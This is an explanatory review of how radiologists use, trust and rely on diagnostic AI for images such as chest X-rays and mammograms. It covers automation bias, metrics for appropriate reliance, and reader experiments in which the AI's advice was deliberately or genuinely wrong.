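# How clinicians use and trust diagnostic AI that reads images and other inputs

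## What diagnostic AI assistants do and what trusting them means

A diagnostic AI assistant is software that gives a clinician advice about a diagnosis while the clinician keeps the final decision. Most work on medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Some mark a suspicious spot, some score a risk, and the newest write a whole preliminary report. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that Golshani and Joseph counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to December 2025, of which the agency's radiology panel had handled 1,094. An authorisation allows a company to sell a product but doesn't show that anybody uses it. Digital Health News' *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* reports on use in the UK, based on the Royal College of Radiologists'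 2025 census, which the clinical directors of all UK radiology departments answered. Three-quarters of departments now use AI, up from 69% in 2024, most often to help spot abnormalities.

An assistant's value depends heavily on what clinicians do with its advice. Correct advice helps only if a radiologist uses it, and following wrong advice can cause an error that would not have happened without the software.

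### One chest X-ray, from request to report

A doctor in an emergency department requests a chest X-ray for a breathless patient and adds a line of clinical history. A radiographer takes the image, which goes into the hospital's archive and joins the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist opens it, compares it with any earlier images, dictates a report and signs it. The doctor then treats the patient based partly on that report.

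Charlene Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, describe a Singapore hospital that used AI at several points in this sequence. Eight radiologists reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first without AI from an ordinary first-in, first-out worklist, and then, four weeks later, from a list that AI had sorted. The software looked for ten findings and gave each image one of four priority levels. Air around the lung (pneumothorax) made an image critical, fluid around the lung or a nodule made it urgent, scarring made it non-urgent, and an image with none of the ten findings was classed as normal. When a radiologist opened an image, each suspected finding appeared as a tag with a probability and a heat map, a coloured overlay on the suspicious region. The radiologist accepted or rejected each tag, and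 the software put the accepted ones into a report template. The radiologist then typed in anything else, such as a catheter or a bone lesion.

With AI, the median time from opening an image to finishing its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal images. The AI session always came second and used the same images, so practice may explain part of the drop. The final report fully matched the AI's findings in 51.1% of cases. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% and added one in 3.1%. The removals may be a sign of active oversight, as Liew and colleagues interpret them, but they could also mean that the software marks too much. The few additions could mean either that the software rarely misses any of its ten findings or that radiologists seldom look hard for what it has not tagged. Nobody checked the images against a better test such as CT, so the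 percentages measure agreement, not accuracy.

The Singapore product combines jobs that US regulation keeps apart. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has separate categories for them:

| Job | What the clinician gets | Limits in the US definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | A notice that an image may be urgent | No marks on the image; no case leaves the queue |
| Detection | A mark on a part of the image | No triage and no recommended diagnosis |
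| Diagnosis | A characterisation of a lesion, such as how suspicious it looks for cancer | The clinician makes the diagnostic and treatment decisions |
| Detection and diagnosis | The location of a finding and a characterisation of it | No replacement for the clinician's own full review |

The maker of the Singapore software sells a triage product in the US that covers only pneumothorax and fluid around the lung. According to the clearance text on Innolitics, the product sorts the worklist and does not direct attention to any part of the image, so the radiologist learns that something may be wrong but has to find it unaided. By contrast, Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* that qXR-Detect, which the FDA cleared for chest X-rays, covers findings in the lung, heart, bone and other regions.

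Risk scores are a somewhat different kind of advice. Qure.ai's qCT CAC measures calcium in the heart's arteries on a chest CT and puts the patient in one of four risk groups, according to *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). A radiologist can see the calcium on the scan but not the patient's chance of heart disease, and so can check only part of this advice by eye.

### Detectors and vision-language models

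A single-finding detector takes an image and returns a number for one finding. Someone has to choose the threshold that turns the number into a yes or a no. Products that cover ten findings mostly extend this approach. They give a separate answer for each finding on a fixed list and no answer for anything else.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. The company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes one that uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's clinical history and earlier reports to draft a report, which a radiologist then edits and signs. Suppose an X-ray shows a white patch at the base of the right lung. A detector that uses only this image would return the same probability of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) whether the patch appeared yesterday or two years ago. A model that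 also had an earlier scan without the patch and a note about fever could write that the patch is new and fits pneumonia. If the earlier scan showed the same patch, the model could write that nothing has changed.

The richer output can also be wrong in more ways. A draft may be right about the patch and wrong about its side, its size or whether it has grown. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, told Palmer (2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*) that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. She said they can also still hallucinate, meaning they report things that are not in the image. Checking for more findings also produces more false alarms. If a model considers 100 possible findings and wrongly reports each one in 1% of the patients who do not have it, drafts for healthy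 patients will contain an average of one false finding each. A detector for a single finding with the same error rate would raise one false alarm per 100 healthy patients.

Some drafting software works differently. The Singapore tool filled in a template using a detector's tags. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that it had received European certification for a CT product that detects 182 findings and passes them to a reporting system for use in a draft.

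At the end of 2026, tools that sort worklists, mark findings, characterise lesions or score risks are in routine use. Report drafting by vision-language models is still investigational in the US. Palmer found in June that the FDA had authorised none of these models, though radiology practices were already using them under research protocols. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes one such arrangement, in which radiologists confirm, edit or reject each of the model's observations. In the UK, 11% of departments reported in the census that they use AI to draft reports, though some may be counting tools that only tidy up dictated text.

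### When the reader sees the advice

Radiologists who interpret images are called readers in this literature, and when a reader sees the AI's output matters a good deal. The FDA's guidance on testing detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), distinguishes two ways of using the AI. In concurrent reading, the output is available from the start, as it was in Singapore. In second-reader use, also called sequential reading, the clinician interprets the image alone and sees the output immediately afterwards.

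In sequential reading, the reader records a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers can see each change of mind and whether it was for the better. But this takes longer, and readers may be inclined to defend an answer they have already given. In concurrent reading, a wrong mark from the AI can misdirect the reader's search from the start, and researchers have to estimate what the reader would have seen alone from a separate session without AI. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers don't remember the cases.

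A third order makes the AI one of two independent readers. It comes from breast screening in Europe, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which used an AI system in this workflow for 55,000 women. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes two variants, both from Ng and colleagues. In one, the AI's answer counts as the second reading only if it agrees with the first radiologist's; otherwise a second radiologist reads the case. A simulation on more than 280,000 examinations suggested that this could remove up to 87% of second human readings while maintaining screening performance. In the other, two radiologists read as usual, and a case goes to an arbitrator if the AI flags it and neither radiologist does. In routine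 practice this found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

When clinicians read a case without seeing the AI's output, the AI can't influence their first opinion. It instead influences whoever settles the disagreement, and in the second variant that person weighs the reading of two colleagues against the AI's.

### Right and wrong advice

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. False-positive advice reports a disease the patient does not have, and false-negative advice misses one the patient has. These terms apply to the AI alone, the reader alone and the reader with AI, and the figures can differ among the three.

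In an invented example, a pneumothorax detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 20 of every 1,000 patients have the condition.

| | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No pneumothorax | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the tool's 116 alerts are right (about 16%), so its alerts deserve a sceptical second look. All but two of its 884 negative answers are right, although each of the two misses could be dangerous. How far a radiologist should trust the tool therefore depends on which answer it gives, even though its accuracy is fixed.

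The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many of the patients have the disease. If half of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, the same detector would give 450 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of its alerts would be correct. This matters for reading the research because experimenters commonly add diseased cases to their test sets so that they need fewer images. The FDA accepts the practice but warns that readers will probably perform differently than they do in clinical work.

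Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because it catches more disease and also produces more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the trade-off in one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a study of 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI examinations in which AI assistance raised the AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. At one fixed threshold, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Even with AI, readers gave a positive result to about half of the patients who did not have significant cancer.

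### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, use trust to mean a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on expectations about how the system will perform. A radiologist trusts software in this sense when they let it sort the worklist, knowing that a scan showing a pneumothorax may stay at the bottom if the software misses it.

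Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice. When a Singapore radiologist kept a nodule tag, that was adherence, and when the radiologist deleted it, that was an override. Trust and reliance often go together, but a radiologist may think poorly of a tool and still accept its tags at two in the morning with eighty images waiting. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used mainly clinicians' self-reports, which are weak evidence about reliance.

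Deference is narrower than adherence: the clinician lets the AI's answer stand in for their own judgement. Imagine a junior doctor who sees a faint line across a wrist bone, reads "no fracture" on the screen, and sends the patient home because the software has surely seen more wrists. A doctor who had looked carefully and found no line would have left exactly the same record. Telling deference from agreement requires some evidence of what the clinician thought first. (Engineers also use "defer" the other way round, for an AI that hands a difficult case to a human.)

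Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own reading. In a mammography experiment that *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites, trainees were right in about 80% of cases when the AI was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. Experts were as susceptible as trainees when the AI wrongly suggested downgrading a correct finding. The two percentages don't include a baseline without AI advice, so the gap between them overstates the harm from wrong advice if correct advice also improved accuracy.

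Over-reliance means following wrong advice in a particular case, whereas automation bias is a tendency across many cases. For example, software may mark the shadow of a nipple as a lung nodule, leading the radiologist to report a nodule and the patient to have an unnecessary CT scan. The radiologist may also miss a real nodule because the software didn't mark it.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. For example, the software correctly marks a small pneumothorax, but a radiologist who has dismissed a dozen false marks that day takes it for a fold of skin. Settled mistrust of this kind is called algorithmic aversion. The same review suggests that an expert who starts out averse can develop automation bias as the tool becomes familiar.

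Trust calibration is the match between how much a clinician trusts a tool's advice and how often that advice is right. A well-calibrated clinician can know that a tool is right roughly nine times in ten without knowing which cases it gets wrong. Appropriate reliance, which is harder, means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring appropriate reliance.

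### What each kind of study can answer

Theoretical work sets out what good reliance would be and how to score it. It cannot show how clinicians behave.

Reader experiments can measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly. Clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without AI, and the researchers know the right answers and sometimes plant wrong advice. These experiments are less realistic than clinical practice, since no patient depends on the answer and the mix of cases is often artificial. Much of the evidence is of this type. Strong and colleagues found 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnostic interpretation. Of those 88, 67 compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI, and 42 of the 67 had several readers or had the same readers work both ways. About 86% of the 140 studies reported favourable results, but Strong and colleagues caution against treating that as an estimate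 of how well clinicians and AI work together, because the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance.

Tests of models without clinicians measure how often the advice is right and what causes errors, such as a misleading clinical note. A silent trial does this on live cases while hiding the output from the treating clinicians. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at several centres of software that picks out normal chest X-rays. Neither design can measure how much clinicians rely on the advice, because no clinician acts on it.

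Interviews and surveys show why clinicians accept or reject a tool and what they want from it, though people do not always judge their own habits accurately. Observing routine use shows what clinicians do under real workloads, but researchers usually cannot reliably tell which answers were right. Patient trials test whether patients end up better off, ideally by randomly assigning patients or clinics to care with or without AI. These trials are slow and need many patients when the disease is rare, and the software may already be out of date by the time the results are published.

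## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

Parasuraman and Riley set out the basic terms for reliance in 1997, drawing on research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which Parasuraman and Riley attribute mostly to false alarms. These are often frequent because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how well people will then perform. An example might be a hospital that buys a detection tool and immediately halves the time allowed for each scan.

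According to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), trust that exceeds what a machine can do may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it may lead to disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

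Lee and See assess trust by whether its overall level matches the system's capability (calibration), how finely it follows differences in capability (resolution), and whether it attaches to particular functions and situations or only to the system as a whole (specificity). Suppose a chest X-ray tool is excellent at finding pneumothorax and poor at finding nodules. A radiologist who trusts every tag equally, based on the tool's average accuracy, is well calibrated overall but will accept too many nodule tags and reject too many pneumothorax tags.

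### Four outcomes of taking advice

Researchers who study behaviour need to know, for each case, whether the AI's advice was right and whether the reader followed it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on the four possible combinations, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to an experiment on used-car prices.

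| | Reader follows the advice | Reader overrides the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Harmful override |
| Advice is wrong | Harmful adherence | Corrective override |

In a single case, harmful adherence is over-reliance and a harmful override is under-reliance. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, correct adherence and corrective overrides give the right answer, and the other two outcomes give the wrong one.

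In an invented example, an AI gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 cases and is right in 80. Three readers use it. Dr Ames always follows its advice. Dr Bell follows 90% of the right advice and overrides 40% of the wrong advice. Dr Cole follows 95% of the right advice and overrides 60% of the wrong advice.

| | Ames | Bell | Cole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct adherence | 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Harmful override | 0 | 8 | 4 |
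| Harmful adherence | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Corrective override | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Right answers | 80 | 80 | 88 |

Ames and Bell have the same accuracy, but Ames adds nothing to the AI, while Bell corrects eight of its errors and introduces eight new ones. Bell is the better reader for patients if those corrections catch cancers the AI missed and the new errors lead only to unnecessary follow-up scans. Ames is better if Bell instead prevents unnecessary scans but misses cancers the AI found.

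Counting how often a reader follows the AI isn't enough either, since Bell and Cole both follow it in 84 cases. For yes-or-no decisions, though, Schoeffer and colleagues show that three percentages together fix all four outcomes: the AI's accuracy, the reader's rate of adherence and the final accuracy. Solving their equations gives

correct adherence = (AI accuracy + adherence + final accuracy − 100) / 2

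which for Cole is (80 + 84 + 88 − 100) / 2 = 76. The other three outcomes follow by subtraction. This is handy for reading older studies that published only totals.

A reader's gain over the AI is the number of corrective overrides minus the number of harmful ones. Cole's is 12 − 4 = 8. To beat the AI, a reader needs more than half of their overrides to be corrective, and someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong should not expect to achieve that. If Bell had picked the 16 overrides at random, about 13 would have rejected correct advice, and the expected score would have been about 70. So Bell has some skill at spotting the AI's errors, but only enough to match the AI's score.

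Matching the accuracy of the AI alone gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose Cole keeps the same habits with an AI that is right in 95 cases out of 100. Cole now scores about 93, worse than the AI alone, because there are only five errors to correct and 95 right answers that Cole might wrongly override.

When a diagnosis has more than two possible answers, a clinician can override wrong advice and still be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 low-confidence items, of which the AI got 46 right. With one form of assistance, participants adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, their own answer was right only 28.9% of the time. These were not clinical decisions, but a doctor choosing among five possible causes of a shadow on the lung is in a similar position.

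### Measuring a change of mind

The four outcomes leave out what the reader would have done alone. Bell followed right advice in 72 cases but may have reached the same answer in most of them without any help. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and another afterwards. They then leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

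- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

AI reliance and self-reliance are both scored from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

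Suppose Bell, working alone, would have been right in 70 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, and never abandons an answer that the AI shares. With the AI, Bell is right in 72 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. Right advice changed Bell's mind in only 2 of the 10 cases where Bell needed it, a relative AI reliance of 0.2. Bell kept the right answer in 8 of the 12 cases where only the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0.67. Bell's adherence to right advice looks excellent mainly because Bell already agreed with the AI in 70 of the 72 cases where Bell followed it. Bell would have scored 82 alone but scores 80 with the AI, a loss the earlier table doesn't show.

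This method needs a first answer, so it suits sequential reading, whereas the four-outcome scheme also works when the AI's output is on screen from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't begin with an independent human answer. The method also loses some information by leaving out cases where the first answer matches the AI's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament for teams of people and AI agents, in which discussion led to the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither side had it at first. Schemmer and colleagues regard such cases as collaboration, not reliance, and don't count them.

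Researchers have not settled on one method of measuring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured it through behaviour. Ten of them compared only the advice with the final answer, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, in which researchers examine all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer to judge whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

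Two studies that use different methods could report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour. For example, a radiologist might miss a fracture that the software also misses, so that the final report is wrong. The simplest method counts this as over-reliance, Cabitza's scheme classes it as detrimental reliance, and Schemmer's method does not count it. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so researchers have tried these measures mostly on people with no expertise in the task.

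### When disease is rare

The invented AI above was wrong in one case in five. Screening is very different. Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and that the AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 10,000 women the results would be:

| | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| No cancer | 497 | 9,443 | 9,940 |
| Total | 551 | 9,449 | 10,000 |

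About one in ten AI-positive cases is a cancer, as is about one in 1,575 AI-negative cases. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a reader who called every woman healthy would find no cancers but would be right 99.4% of the time, compared with about 95% for the AI.

A radiologist working with this AI gets very lopsided feedback. Dismissing a positive result is right nine times out of ten, which is how false alarms lead to disuse, but one in ten of the women flagged has cancer. Accepting a negative result is right 1,574 times out of 1,575. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about three cancers that the AI had missed. If they missed one too, they might not find out until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening. Searching each AI-negative image as if there were no AI takes effort and almost never finds a cancer, so it would be natural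 for radiologists to search more quickly and less carefully over time.

Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. A busy screening list combines a heavy workload with negative AI results that are nearly always right, which is a reason to expect vigilance to fall. However, their work covers automation in general and gives no figure for radiologists.

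These conditions are hard to reproduce in experiments. To show readers 50 cancers that this AI had missed, at the natural rate, researchers would need more than 80,000 mammograms, so they use smaller sets with a much higher share of errors. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to pick out fake hotel reviews with the help of software that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong in half of them. This makes errors easy to study, but it also gives participants good reason to stay on guard. They may catch a much larger share of the errors than they would if the AI erred once in 1,575 cases. The mammography experiments with deliberately wrong advice have the same problem.

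An artificial mix of cases can also mislead in the opposite direction. As in the pneumothorax example, most of the AI's positive results are right when half the cases are diseased. A reader could sensibly learn to accept nearly all of them, which would cause many unnecessary recalls in real screening. Comparing two ways of showing the advice on the same set of cases is probably safer than applying the study's absolute rates to practice, but even that comparison could come out differently when errors are rare.

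### When the pair beats both of its members

Complementarity means that a reader with AI does better than both the reader alone and the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues use this to test whether reliance is appropriate overall. Suppose Cole gets 88 answers right with the AI's advice, and the AI alone gets 80. If Cole would have gotten 90 right without the advice, the pair fails the test because the advice lowered Cole's score. Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which the pair only has to beat the AI, so a claim of complementarity can mean either.

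Complementarity doesn't require perfect reliance. Cole handles the advice wrongly in 12 cases and still beats the AI. But the reader and the AI must make different mistakes at least some of the time. If both miss the same faint cancers, even a reader who judges advice well won't find them.

Mishra and colleagues report that, in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. People can fall short of this standard even when AI helps them. A doctor who improves from 70% to 78% with the help of an AI that scores 85% still does worse than the AI alone, but the doctor's patients are better off. The experiments also predate today's models and were not confined to medicine.

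According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a newer synthesis by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in arrangements where one side handed over to the other. Strong and colleagues add that the effects in these studies varied with the clinicians' expertise.

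The trivia tournament shows that complementarity is possible when the task suits it. Gor and colleagues brought together 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, and the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. The teams still failed to use correct AI suggestions in 3.9% of their opportunities and were misled by incorrect ones in 1.7%. But the organisers had commissioned questions that were hard for people and AI in different ways, and patients on a screening list are not chosen that way.

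### Why trust scores and behaviour diverge

Asking clinicians how much they trust a tool is much easier than recording what they do with its advice. The review by Strong and colleagues included 57 healthcare studies that measured trust. Of these, 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and only 6 used calibration measures that compare trust with correctness. They conclude that this literature is too uneven to show how much clinicians' stated trust differs from their reliance, or in which direction.

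Evidence from outside medicine suggests that the gap between reported trust and reliance can be wide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust scale and how often they followed the AI's advice, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39%. Average trust hardly changed (4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, on a seven-point scale), so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

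Lee and See describe an older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Using the scale to identify careless monitors would therefore have picked out the wrong people.

One reason for such gaps is that questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, while reliance is a decision about one image. Lee and See mention that workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. A consultant may think highly of a fracture detector but ignore it on a particular wrist because the break is obvious. The reverse also happens, as with the tired radiologist who accepts tags from a tool they think poorly of. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Raees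 and Papangelis point out that people may also report great trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

A trust score that perfectly predicted how often clinicians follow the AI would not show whether they were right to follow it. Bell and Cole would get the same score because they follow the AI equally often. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends scoring responses to right and wrong AI output separately instead of relying on overall accuracy or users' impressions. Strong and colleagues would keep the trust questionnaires, since trust affects whether clinicians take up a tool at all, but want researchers to also record overrides and measure correct reliance at different error rates and under time pressure.

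## Reader experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Researchers can study over-reliance by making up the AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI. The radiologists used the standard BI-RADS scale, on which 1 and 2 mean normal or benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 are suspicious enough to call for a biopsy. The simulated AI suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

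| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the AI was right | Graded correctly when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. The table also shows under-reliance, as all three groups chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the AI suggested the right one.

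The experiment's weaknesses mostly change how big the effect looks. The gap between the two columns may overstate the harm, because nobody graded the mammograms without advice. The high error rate should have made the radiologists warier than usual, while the ten correct suggestions at the start probably made them more trusting. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since categories 4 and 5 both point to a biopsy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as "signals", meaning they suggest hypotheses for stronger studies to test.

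A later experiment in Milan did include an unaided round. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms with an AI system's output, and secretly shifted the AI's category by one step in 30% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's output first, they followed the altered category in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after giving their own answer, they wrongly revised towards it in 61 of 180 (34%). Because half of the mammograms showed cancer and only six people took part, Pesapane and colleagues present the results as evidence that the bias exists, not as an estimate of how common it is in screening.

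Readers seem to change their minds less when researchers don't alter the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents graded 223 breasts and, four weeks later, reconsidered those grades with a commercial AI product. They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of the breasts that experts placed in category 4 or 5, residents placed 72.0% in those categories without AI and 82.3% with it. However, the residents could see their first grades, which makes it easy to keep them, and no group reconsidered the cases without AI.

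### Cancers that the software missed

A real product may make errors on the same cases that people find difficult, and invented errors can't reproduce that. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore used real mistakes made by Lunit's commercial mammography software. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the software, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

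Taib and colleagues chose cases so that the software correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, raised false alarms on 14 healthy women and correctly cleared six others. For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six).

Readers did better with AI on the cases where it raised false alarms. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader cleared about three of the 14 healthy women alone and five or six with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three prompts that scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI. Readers who were already worried about a spot may have found a score of 35 fairly reassuring.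 If so, the analysis counted the prompt as a false positive even though its score was reasonable advice.

The AI slightly changed how readers looked at the images when it was wrong, but not when it was right. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports these durations for the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports them for the false alarms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes their interpretation that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area and looked more superficially at false prompts.

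Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explained the drop in sensitivity. That seems too strong. With the software, readers fixated about 6% less often, but a typical reader missed nearly half of the cancers that they had found alone and the software had missed. Some readers may well have looked at a lesion and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, and a small change in fixation rate can't rule that out.

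Reading time rose with the number of prompts, from a median of 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more. Taib and colleagues reason that readers can dismiss false alarms, so they would like vendors to reduce missed cancers, but without adding prompts. Lowering the model's threshold would reduce missed cancers but add prompts, so achieving both requires a better model.

The order of the rounds is a bigger problem for the study than its size. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over the six weeks. The two main results are that, with AI, a typical reader recalled fewer of the women with missed cancers for further tests, and fewer of the healthy women with false alarms. The results would look much the same if readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round. A group that read the cases twice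 without AI would have shown how much of the drop this explains.

Some evidence suggests that AI caused much of the drop. *The message matters* summarises experiments with older detection software in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software. The case mix is a separate limitation, since 14 of the software's 20 negative results were wrong, a far higher share than in real screening. The readers also had little experience with AI, according to Hall, so the drop can't come from complacency built up over years of use. More practice might make the drop smaller or larger.

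An earlier eye-tracking experiment had a better result. According to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*, researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports that with AI, the radiologists looked longer at lesions, covered less of the breast overall and were more accurate. Both experiments fit the idea that AI narrows the search, which saves effort when its marks are in the right places. Taib and colleagues had deliberately chosen many cases where the marks were wrong.

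### False alarms and trainees

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms in more detail in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst, and MR angiography is a type of MRI scan that shows the arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial AI software. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans, typically by marking a harmless loop or widening in a vessel. The radiologists first read half of the scans with AI and half without it, then swapped the halves at least four weeks later. This avoids the fixed order that makes the results of Taib and colleagues hard to interpret.

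The three least experienced readers, residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, were certain that there was no aneurysm at 19 of 30 false-alarm sites when they read alone. With AI, they were certain at 7 and recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three board-certified neuroradiologists were certain at 19 of 30 sites with or without AI. The three general radiologists went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance.

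The residents also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Their average reading time fell from 228 to 164 seconds.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. If radiologists do this in practice, their recommendations would look like automation bias even though the AI had not changed their minds. Many readers also assumed that the makers had tuned the AI for high sensitivity, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues had chosen the scans to study false alarms, so the experiment can't show whether that confidence was safe.

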